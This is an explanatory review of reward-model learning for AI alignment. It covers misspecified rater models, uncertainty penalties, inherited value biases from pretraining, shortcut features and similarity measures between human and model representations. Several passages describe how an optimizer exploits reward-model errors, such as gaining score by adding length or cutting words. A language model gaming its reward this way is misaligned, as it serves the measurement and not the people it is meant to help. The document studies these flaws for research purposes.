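A reward model also needs an assumption about how judgments relate to rewards, such as the Bradley–Terry formula. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study the equivalent assumption for robots that infer a reward from human demonstrations. They prove that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed human behaviour can make the inferred reward badly wrong. Their proof changes the person's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the demonstrated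 actions, so the assumed and actual behaviour stay close overall but differ at exactly the points the robot learns from.

This construction is adversarial, and Hong and colleagues consider it unlikely in practice. They also prove an upper bound on the error for cases where the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters, with minimum curvature $c$. The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most $2/c$ times the average divergence between the assumed and actual behaviour. Small errors in the human model led to small errors in the reward, both in simulations with short-sighted or overconfident demonstrators and with demonstrations from ten people playing a lunar landing game.

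These results concern the reward's parameters, not what happens when a system optimizes the reward. If raters are twice as noisy as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the model learns half the true gap between any two answers but still ranks them correctly. Suppose instead that raters favour longer answers by 0.3 points per 100 words, although they wouldn't on reflection. Between two otherwise equal answers that differ by 100 words, they choose the longer one 57% of the time, which is easy to mistake for noise. But an optimizer that adds 1,000 words gains 3 points, and more judgments from the same raters reduce the model's uncertainty about the length bonus without correcting it.

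### Penalizing uncertain answers

One remedy is to make the system more cautious where the reward model is unsure. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings and found that they gave the same answer quite different scores. The usual training objective penalizes moving away from the original language model. Their variance-aware training multiplies each answer's share of that penalty by the variance of its score across reward models.

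In a toy example with three options, the worst option had the least certain score. Ordinary training had a 39% chance of ending up worse than choosing at random, while variance-aware training had a 0.15% chance. But variance-aware training gains less when the scores happen to be accurate.

The exact effect on an answer $y$ follows from maximizing the average of the score $\hat r$ minus the weighted penalty:

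$$\pi(y)=\pi_0(y)\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta\,\sigma^2(y)}-1\right).$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the answer's probabilities before and after training, $\sigma^2(y)$ is the variance of its score, $\beta$ now sets the strength of the penalty, and the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Banerjee and colleagues leave out $\lambda$, which would make the result depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. Their experiments maximize the objective directly, so this mistake doesn't affect them. As the variance grows, an answer's probability approaches about 37% of its original value, whatever its score. The method therefore keeps training from making very uncertain answers more likely, but it doesn't eliminate those the original model already gives.

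Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 language models with each method for several combinations of language model and reward model. The models trained with the variance-aware method had more consistent true rewards, as estimated from another model's scores. This is modest evidence for the method, because any language model that stays closer to its starting point should vary less.

A more serious limitation is that the method needs accurate variances. In the earlier example with 100 unfamiliar options, the model used the same noise variance for every option, so a penalty based on that variance would treat the two groups alike. The spread of scores across ten reward models could reveal the difference if their errors were independent, as Banerjee and colleagues assume. Averaging the scores would then also cut the noise variance of the unfamiliar options from 9 to 0.9. But if all ten lack the same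 feature, or were trained on judgments from raters with the same bias, they will all give the same wrong score. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run overrate the same outputs, which suggests that shared errors are common. Variance-aware training is therefore most useful against errors that differ by chance between reward models, while correcting shared errors requires new judgments, preferably of the answers that optimization selects.

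## What neural reward models inherit from pretraining and design

Reward models from the same pretraining run overrate the same outputs, and one likely reason is that they start with the same measure of how similar two answers are. A developer shapes that measure before collecting any judgments, by choosing which language model to build on and how to turn its hidden states into a score.

### The kernel of a neural network

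A network whose parameters all change also has a kernel, though it is no longer just the dot product of two answers' hidden states. Suppose raters prefer answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$. One small training step on this comparison changes the score of any other answer $z$ by approximately

$$\Delta r(z)\approx\eta\,g\,\big[k(z,y^+)-k(z,y^-)\big],\qquad k(a,b)=\nabla r(a)\cdot\nabla r(b).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the probability the model currently gives the choice the raters didn't make. The gradient $\nabla r(a)$ lists how strongly each parameter affects the score of answer $a$. Under this gradient kernel, two answers are similar if the same changes to the network raise both their scores. If the hidden states are frozen, an answer's gradient is its hidden state, so the kernel is again the dot product of the hidden states.

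For example, let $z$ have similarity 0.8 to the preferred answer and 0.3 to the rejected one, with a learning rate of 0.1. If the model is undecided between the two answers, $g$ is 0.5 and the score of $z$ rises by 0.025. If the model already scores the preferred answer 3 points higher, $g$ is about 0.05 and the score of $z$ rises by only 0.002. Comparisons that the model already predicts confidently have almost no effect on the scores of new answers.

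Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden states are frozen and some linear layer can rank every training pair correctly, gradient descent approaches the direction of the smallest-weight layer that separates every pair by at least 1. Training behaves as if large weights were penalized, even without an explicit penalty.

Once the hidden states change, the kernel changes too. For example, a tiny network might score an answer as $u(v_1x_1+v_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ is accuracy and $x_2$ is politeness. Its gradient kernel gives feature $i$ a weight of $u^2+v_i^2$. If training starts at $u=0.1$ and $v_1=v_2=0$, both features have a weight of 0.01. Suppose the answers in each comparison differ only in accuracy, and training continues in small steps until one more unit of accuracy adds one point to the score. Accuracy then has a weight of 2.0 and politeness a weight of 1.0. A comparison about politeness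 would now move the scores 100 times as far as at the start, even though no earlier comparison involved politeness.

Razin and colleagues note that changing hidden states in a full-sized network add terms that depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. But their predictions for frozen hidden states still held in experiments that trained every parameter. The kernel view therefore seems a reasonable guide to which answers gain or lose reward from a comparison, but a poor guide to the size of the change.

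### Values from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten open reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. Each model scored 263 words as one-word answers to 54 variations of two questions, "What is the greatest thing ever?" and "What is the worst thing ever?" The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure agency (individual goals, as in "success" or "freedom") and communion (relationships, as in "love" or "family").

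When ranking words as the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, was 0.40 to 0.43. If both groups were normally distributed, a random rank from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The difference was clearer among the highest scores, which matter most in optimization. On average, the top ten words for Gemma-based models included five about communion and none about agency, while those for Llama-based models included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

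The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing, which suggests that the models differ in their values and not just in their bias towards certain words. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. The differences for care words also reversed, but those for authority, loyalty and sanctity words had the same direction whether the question was about the greatest or the worst thing, so they may reflect a bias towards the words themselves.

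Ten models from several developers can differ for many reasons. For example, three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to agency and communion words, both after pretraining alone and after instruction tuning.

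They also treated the difference between two language models as a reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second. If a word has probability $p$ under Gemma and $q$ under Llama, its score is

$$\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,\ln\frac{q}{p}.$$

The weighting factor in front of the log ratio keeps words that neither model would ever give as an answer from scoring highly. Without it, a word whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$ would score 6.9, more than the 4.6 for a word that rises from 1% to 99%. With the weighting, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens for the greatest thing, and "Love" came second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

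To find out whether preference data removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. They used Skywork, a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. In the Skywork run, the gap narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stayed open. At 16 comparisons per step, the models had seen about 64,000 comparisons by then and were still on their first pass through the data. The thousands of new comparisons that followed did little to close the gap.

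Across the finished models, the gap depended on the amount of data and very little on its source. Reducing the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on Qwen, a third family of language models, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap with the Llama-based ones remained at 106,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between two reward models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve the base model's preferences.

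Both base models received the same comparisons, so where the resulting reward models disagree, at most one can match the raters. More data seems able to correct this error, but the amount needed depends on the base model. These preference datasets probably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the test may mostly measure how the models behave far from their training data. The gap could be smaller for ordinary answers. Christian and colleagues also trained with low-rank adaptation, which limits the changes to each weight matrix. Full training might overwrite more of what the base model contributed.

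It is not yet clear how the reward model inherits the preference. A newly added linear layer contains no preference between love and freedom, so the preference presumably comes from the hidden states. These determine which words' scores rise when the raters approve of something else.

### What earlier training leaves behind

Experiments with agents in mazes show more directly how early training can affect what a network learns later. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) trained each agent to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some agents on a different goal. Afterwards, it tested each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

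The agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never seen in training. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores predicted which of two objects the agent reached more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When both goals shared a feature, the preference for that feature grew stronger, and the preference for the second goal's new feature grew less than it otherwise would have.

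Brown and Young reproduce much of this with a simple model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features. If training on goal $o$ continues until that goal has value $v$, the value of any object $x$ becomes

$$V_{\text{new}}(x)=V_{\text{old}}(x)+\frac{k(x,o)}{k(o,o)}\,\big(v-V_{\text{old}}(o)\big),$$

where $k$ is a similarity between objects that the researchers fit to the agents' choices. This is the posterior mean after one noiseless judgment, with the values from the previous stage as the default values.

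Suppose a shared shape adds 3 to the similarity of two objects, a shared colour adds 1, and $v=1$. The table shows the values after different training.

| Object | Red cross only | Red cross, then black cross | Black cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Black cross | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red ring | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Black ring | 0 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

After the first stage, the black cross has a value of 0.75 because of its shape, so only 0.25 is left to learn in the second stage. Blackness gets a quarter of the value it would have had without the first stage. The agent still prefers red to black, although its most recent goal was black.

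If pretraining acts as the first stage for a reward model, preference data will mostly correct the scores that the inherited features get wrong. Where those features already predict the raters' choices, a better feature has little error left to explain. This could be partly why the gap between Llama and Gemma is so persistent.

The comparison is loose, because Brown and Young trained agents rather than reward models, and used only one task, one architecture and one random seed per agent. Image networks of this kind are known to favour shape. A version of their model that ignored the order of the stages fit almost as well, so order accounted for only a small part of the variation.

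### Two ways to compute a score

The two types of reward model that Razin and colleagues compare are called explicit and implicit. An explicit reward model is the usual type, with a linear layer on the final hidden state. An implicit reward model instead uses the probability of the answer:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model during training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and $\beta$ is a constant. Direct preference optimization trains a language model through this kind of reward.

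The two have different kernels. With frozen hidden states, the explicit model compares only the final hidden states of two answers. The implicit model compares every token of one answer with every token of the other:

$$k(a,b)=\beta^2\sum_{i,j}(h_i\cdot h'_j)\,\big[(e_i-p_i)\cdot(e'_j-p'_j)\big].$$

The sum runs over positions $i$ in answer $a$ and $j$ in answer $b$. At each position, $h$ is the hidden state before the token, $e$ is a list with a 1 for the actual token and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ lists the probabilities the model gave to all tokens. The part in square brackets is usually negative when two different tokens would each fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do, so this kernel can treat synonyms as opposites.

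Suppose a question has four one-word answers, "yes", "sure", "no" and "nope", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Raters prefer "yes" to "no". A small training step on the implicit model changes the four scores in proportion to $+0.8$, $-0.2$, $-1.2$ and $-0.2$. The scores of "sure" and "nope" fall by the same amount, so the step doesn't teach the model which of the two is better. An explicit model would raise "sure" above "nope" if its hidden state for "sure" resembled that of "yes" more than that of "no".

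Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all the training answers are single tokens and the hidden states are frozen, an implicit model ranks unseen tokens no better than chance, however good its hidden states are. With longer answers, it can do worse than chance. They trained implicit and explicit models to prefer four answers that expressed agreement with a statement to four that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly, and the explicit models also ranked paraphrases perfectly. The implicit models ranked paraphrases correctly only about 2% of the time.

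The difference was smaller but still clear on realistic data. The researchers trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in both ways, first on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and then on RewardMATH, a dataset of mathematical answers. To create a token-level shift, they tested the models trained on chat with paraphrased and translated answers, and those trained on mathematics with a different set of mathematical answers.

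| Training data | Test cases | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Token-level shift | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Token-level shift | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, as the theory predicts. They also did worse on new chat from the same distribution, presumably because new answers to familiar kinds of questions express similar content in different words. But the implicit models trained on chat were about ten points better on mathematics and code, which the theory doesn't explain. So the better design depends on which new situations the developer expects.

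Another possible explanation was that implicit models have a harder task because they must learn to generate good answers as well as recognize them. To test this, Razin and colleagues used a puzzle where a route through a graph is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit models, but didn't generate any correct routes.

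### Shortcuts as misplaced weight

A shortcut feature such as length can dominate a reward model that also represents what people value, if the prior gives the shortcut much more weight. Suppose the true reward is accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and length is 0.9 in training, and the judgments have a noise variance of 1. The prior variance of the coefficient is 1 for length but only 0.01 for accuracy. If the sample has the same correlation, the average coefficients are as follows.

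| Judgments | Coefficient on accuracy | Coefficient on length |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

After 100 judgments, with normally distributed features, the model correctly ranks 88% of pairs that resemble the training data, but only 57% when length no longer predicts accuracy. Unlike an error caused by a missing feature, this one can be corrected with more judgments, as long as the raters aren't biased towards length. But by the conservation law, the learnability that goes to length isn't available for other patterns. The extreme case is Wynn and colleagues' length kernel, which represents only length.

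PRISM reduces the influence of several shortcuts at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) start by averaging an ordinary kernel over every version of an answer that a shortcut operation could produce, such as shorter and longer versions. The resulting group-invariant kernel can't distinguish answers that differ only in length. Computing it exactly is intractable, so they prove that random features can approximate it.

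What they train with is simpler. A program measures each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy from 0 to 10. If $\Phi_j$ is the measurement of shortcut $j$, the loss for one comparison is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(y^+)-r(y^-)-\lambda_1K\big)+\lambda_2\sum_j\mathrm{corr}(r,\Phi_j)^2,$$

$$K=\sum_j\alpha_j\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(\Phi_j(y^+)-\Phi_j(y^-))^2}{\omega_j^2}\Big),$$

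where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula, the weights $\alpha_j$ add up to 1, and $\omega_j$ is a length scale. The value of $K$ is near 1 when two answers have similar shortcut features, and the model must then separate their scores by a slightly wider margin. This makes pairs that shortcuts can't separate count for more. The last term, computed over a batch of answers, penalizes any correlation between the score and a shortcut.

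This practical kernel isn't invariant to length, because it compares the lengths of the two answers. It also does little by itself, since the margin term can increase a comparison's effect on the model by at most about 10% ($\lambda_1$ never exceeds 0.1). The correlation penalty probably accounts for more of the result.

PRISM scored 87.8 on RewardBench, compared with 87.0 for the next best method that Ye and colleagues tested. On RM-Bench, which includes misleading differences in style, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1%. PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, while an ordinary reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. But on the hardest RM-Bench comparisons, PRISM was right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while another model reached 53.0%. Some misleading feature was evidently still affecting PRISM's scores. The RM-Bench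 models also had different training data, so a lead of 0.9 points is weak evidence for the method.

**CARD** removes the shortcut from the representation before training the reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate each text, and that some of these depend on a known marker of the bias, such as a phrase that flatters the user. They train a network to compress texts into two groups of variables and reconstruct the texts from them. A penalty keeps the first group statistically independent of the marker. The reward model takes only that group as input, so its kernel treats two texts as identical if they differ only in the second group.

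Ng and colleagues prove that this can recover all the information that is independent of the marker if the remaining variables respond strongly enough to it. Their tests used small models, BERT and GPT-2, and biases that they created themselves. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied correct answers in training but less often in testing. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour in training and negative ones mentioned size, and the test data weakened or reversed this pattern. These are the lowest accuracies across the test distributions:

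| Reward model | Flattering phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| Earlier invariance method | 54% | 34% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

Most of the improvement on shoe reviews probably came from the compressed representation rather than from removing the marked variables. When Ng and colleagues gave the reward model both groups of variables, its lowest accuracy was already 55%, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Removing the marked group added only five points, but it reduced a direct measure of bias towards the two concepts from 0.42 to 0.15.

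A developer who can't name the bias could use differences between raters instead. Ng and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the variables that every rater relies on can be recovered from the raters' separate judgments. The method would keep any bias that all raters share, and it could discard honesty if even one rater ignored it. Their experiments don't test this version of the method.

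### Removing something people value

Both methods can remove too much, because a feature that correlates with a shortcut may be something people care about. Suppose people want depth, and the correlation between depth and length is 0.8. If both are normally distributed, the best score uncorrelated with length is depth minus 0.8 times length. It ranks only 70% of pairs correctly, whereas length alone would rank 80% correctly.

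The corrected score also introduces a new error that an optimizer can exploit. It is higher for the shorter of two equally deep answers, so a language model trained against it would learn to cut words. The developer wants a score that doesn't change with length when depth stays the same. Such a score would still correlate with length if deep answers tend to be long. Comparisons between long and short answers of equal depth would help more than a penalty on the correlation.

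CARD creates a more serious problem if depth itself depends on the marker. CARD then assigns depth to the second group and discards it, so the reward model lacks that feature. PRISM's penalties are weak enough that the model can keep some of the correlation. But the shortcuts that Ye and colleagues measure include creativity and helpfulness, so the penalty as written discourages the reward model from scoring helpful answers higher.

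### Similarity that depends on the purpose

Sometimes a feature matters for one purpose but not for another, so no fixed kernel is right for both. GIFT (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a method for robots, makes similarity depend on the user's goal. If the user is packing a paintbrush for an art class, modelling clay should count as similar to the paintbrush, but a toothbrush should not. If the user wants to set aside painting supplies, the clay becomes irrelevant.

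GPT-4o infers the user's unstated intent by comparing the user's demonstrations with movements the user didn't choose, and summarizes the difference in words such as "pack art supplies". When the robot meets a new object, GPT-4o decides whether it is relevant to that intent. The robot then treats a relevant object as the corresponding object from training and an irrelevant one as a distraction. The reward function learned from the demonstrations stays the same, so the method changes only the link between new cases and old ones, much like changing only the cross similarities.

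Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, measuring how often the reward picked the better of two movements. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20% on the two more complex tasks, packing a bag and filling a drawer, and by 7% on the two simpler ones. The alternatives used image similarity, the similarity of written descriptions, or GPT-4o without an inferred intent. Image and text similarity placed toothbrushes and broomsticks close to paintbrushes, and modelling clay far from them. Using the correct answers to adjust the similarity threshold mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

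GIFT depends on inferring the intent at the right level of generality. "Pack the paintbrush" would be too narrow, and "pack useful things" too broad. GIFT doesn't measure uncertainty about the intent or prompt the user to clarify it when uncertainty is high. In the experiments, the robot also received clean descriptions of every object, which a camera might not provide.

Because relevance in GIFT is yes-or-no, the method can also treat objects as equivalent when people would want to distinguish them. A craft knife is an art supply, so the robot could score packing it the same as packing a paintbrush, even if the bag belongs to a small child.

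## Where human and machine similarity agree

A developer who wants a reward model to tell a craft knife from a paintbrush could ask people how similar the two are and check the model's kernel against their answers. This helps only if the comparison covers the pairs that affect the model's predictions in new cases and people's sense of similarity is a good guide to what they value.

### How researchers measure it

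The simplest way to measure human similarity judgments is to ask people to rate how similar pairs of items are. Psychologists can't observe mental representations directly, but *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) explains that similarity judgments capture how people generalize from one thing to another. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 1,225 for 50 items to 1.7 million for 1,854. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that this growth limited early studies.

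In another method, people see three items and pick the odd one out. Their choice shows which two items they find most alike, without their having to rate similarity numerically. THINGS, a dataset of photographs of 1,854 objects, has 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people. There are about a billion possible triplets, so researchers must infer most of the similarities from a small sample. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), people instead see two pairs of items and choose the pair whose items are more alike.

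Researchers usually compare people with a model by correlating human and model similarities across every pair. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the similarities, while Pearson's correlation also uses their sizes. The score needs an upper bound because people disagree with one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) split its participants into two random groups and used the agreement between the groups as this bound.

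Different measures of agreement between human and machine similarity give similar results. In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) scored 491 image models in three ways. Rank correlation and agreement on triplets ordered the models almost identically (the two measures had a correlation of 0.992). Pearson's correlation differed more from the triplet measure (0.824) and seemed to predict the models' performance best, so the sizes of people's ratings contain some information that their order lacks.

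### Equal correlations, opposite decisions

All of these measures average over pairs, so they can hide the errors that matter. In the table below, raters have rated stealing candy $-1$ and returning a wallet $+1$, without noise. Stealing a car and stealing a bicycle are new situations. The similarities are invented, but all three columns are valid kernels.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
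| Car theft and bicycle theft | 0.7 | **0.3** | 0.7 |
| Car theft and candy theft | 0.6 | 0.6 | **0.2** |
| Bicycle theft and candy theft | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Candy theft and returning the wallet | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.3 |
| Car theft and returning the wallet | 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.6** |
| Bicycle theft and returning the wallet | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *Rank correlation with people* | | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| *Predicted score for car theft* | −0.57 | −1.33 | +0.57 |
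| *Predicted score for bicycle theft* | −0.57 | −1.33 | −0.57 |

Each model puts two similarities in the wrong order. Their rank correlations with people's similarity judgments are equal, and so are their Pearson correlations (0.43). Model A overestimates how bad both new thefts are, but a robot using it would leave the car and the bicycle alone, whereas a robot using model B would steal the car.

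One of model A's two errors has no effect because the posterior mean never uses the similarity between two new cases. If the developer computes the rank correlation from the four cross similarities alone, model A scores 1.0 and model B scores 0.2. Wynn and colleagues separated their alignment scores this way. Even a correlation over cross similarities could be high despite a few bad errors among thousands of new cases, and a system that searches for high scores would tend to find those errors.

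### Near neighbours and broad categories

An overall correlation also mixes agreement at different scales. Two agents can agree on which few cases are closest to a given case but disagree about how categories are arranged, such as whether theft is closer to fraud or to rudeness. The reverse is also possible. If a test set has 20 equally common categories, about 95% of random pairs come from different categories, so the correlation mostly measures agreement about how categories are arranged.

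When a new situation has close precedents, a reward model's score depends on those near neighbours. A model trained on judgments of many thefts from shops can score the theft of an unfamiliar snack without information about how theft relates to blackmail. But it needs to distinguish between similar acts, such as cutting off an elder's beard to shame him and cutting it off to shave him. If raters have judged only theft and lying, the score for the first case of blackmail depends on how the prior arranges broad kinds of acts, and the length scale has to be long enough for the model to use that arrangement.

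Researchers use a different measure for each kind of agreement. Neighbour overlap is the share of each item's $k$ nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once, and the directions along which the items vary most dominate the result.

### Do models converge on one representation?

These measures are central to a dispute about whether neural networks come to represent the world in the same way. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. If it were true, a developer's choice of base model would matter less for the reward model's kernel as base models became more capable. Their evidence came from 1,024 captioned images. The more capable a language model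 was, the better its similarities between the captions agreed with an image model's similarities between the images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons other than shared structure. CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and it rises with the number of dimensions per item. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

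To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption goes with which image and recompute the final score, including the search over layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold $t$ that unrelated representations rarely exceed. If the maximum score is 1, they then rescale a raw score $s$ to $(s-t)/(1-t)$, or to zero if $s$ is below $t$. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

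After this calibration, the correlation between CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models also disagreed on the distances between neighbours. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods, and that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears.

The size of the test set affects how local those neighbourhoods are. Among 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it because there is nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between image and text models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. In a collection with more cars, a car's nearest neighbour may be one in the same pose for an image model, but a caption naming the same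 make for a language model. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. They conclude that image and text models share coarse categories but organize the details differently. By the same reasoning, a model that agrees with people about which of 50 everyday actions are most alike may still disagree with them on fine moral distinctions.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the comparison between CKA and neighbour overlap because CKA is global and depends on distances, whereas neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which items are related. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores distances. It counts the links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. After calibration,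 this measure also rose with model ability, and across 204 pairs of models it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with neighbour overlap.

They then required the distances to match as well, by giving each shared link a weight of

$$e^{-|\ln(d_1/d_2)|/\tau},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. At $\tau=0.1$, a link that is 10% longer in one model than in the other gets a weight of 0.39. The table shows how much of the original agreement remained.

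| Strictness | Near neighbours | Spanning tree |
|---|---|---|
| $\tau=1$ | 86% | 83% |
| $\tau=0.1$ | 39% | 35% |
| $\tau=0.01$ | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter weights always lower the score, so these drops alone are weak evidence. Agreement also rose less with model ability as the weights became stricter, which is more informative. The percentages are roughly what one would get if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15–20%, a moderate disagreement. This estimate covers only links found in both models, in the layers that matched best, so other distances probably agree less.

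*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) weakens both sides' conclusions about global structure. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. In a test on 136 pairs of models, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links shared by both models' trees. Comparing trees, supposedly a global measure, therefore mostly repeats a local one. The remaining links matched more often than chance, but with no clear trend as model size increased.

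Shi and colleagues also find that calibration alone can remove a trend, because the threshold for CKA rises with the effective number of dimensions in a model's layers. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to $-0.85$, though this family had only three sizes. When they fixed the layer in advance instead of searching for the best match, and prepared the data as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested, so it is still unclear whether models converge globally.

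Shi and colleagues also tried to convert one model's squared distances into another's. Allowing any increasing curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than a straight line did. The image and language models differed in which items they represented as similar, and a developer couldn't fix that by adjusting the kernel's length scale or shape.

### Why kernels use distances

A kernel uses the distances between cases to determine how much each judgment counts, so the size of the distances matters as well as their order. Suppose two models use a squared-exponential kernel with $\gamma=1$, and a new theft is at distance 1 from the only judged theft in the first model and at distance 2 in the second. If the judged theft scored $-1$, the new one scores $-0.37$ in the first model and $-0.02$ in the second. A learner that copied the judgment of the nearest case would give the new theft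 $-1$ in both models, because it uses only the order of the distances.

*Unifying Principles of Generalization* (Wu, Meder and Schulz, 2024) reviews Shepard's law, that generalization falls off exponentially with distance in a psychological space. Shepard explained this by assuming that things with the same consequence occupy a region of that space, and that the learner doesn't know how far the region extends.

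On a line, a region of length $s$ placed at random around one case also contains a case at distance $d$ with probability $1-d/s$, or zero if $d$ exceeds $s$. If the learner's probability density for the length is $se^{-s}$, the average over all lengths is

$$\int_d^\infty\Big(1-\frac ds\Big)\,s\,e^{-s}\,ds=e^{-d}.$$

This is the exponential kernel with a length scale of 1. Other beliefs about the length give somewhat different curves. Wu and colleagues note that the squared-exponential kernel generalizes similarly. The argument justifies using distances only in a space where people's generalization depends on distance, and a model's embedding may not be one.

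### Human alignment and learning from few examples

Two models can agree with each other and both differ from people, so the dispute over convergence doesn't settle how closely their similarity judgments match ours. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes a direct comparison by Du and colleagues of odd-one-out judgments by people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 on the 1,854 THINGS objects. The models' judgments agreed strongly with people's and produced interpretable dimensions, such as whether an object is related to animals. These models are old, and judgments about objects provide little evidence about moral similarity.

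Sucholutsky and Griffiths asked whether alignment with people helps a model learn from few examples. In their theory, a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cup than to the spoon?" If the learner's representation reverses a share $\epsilon$ of the answers, it needs more of them by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1+\epsilon\log_2\epsilon+(1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)}.$$

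The factor is 1.9 when 10% of the answers are reversed and 5.3 when 25% are. At 50% the answers contain no information. At 90% the factor is 1.9 again, because a learner that has the reversal rate can flip every answer, leaving only 10% wrong. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between alignment and learning speed, in which models with high or low alignment learn faster than those in between.

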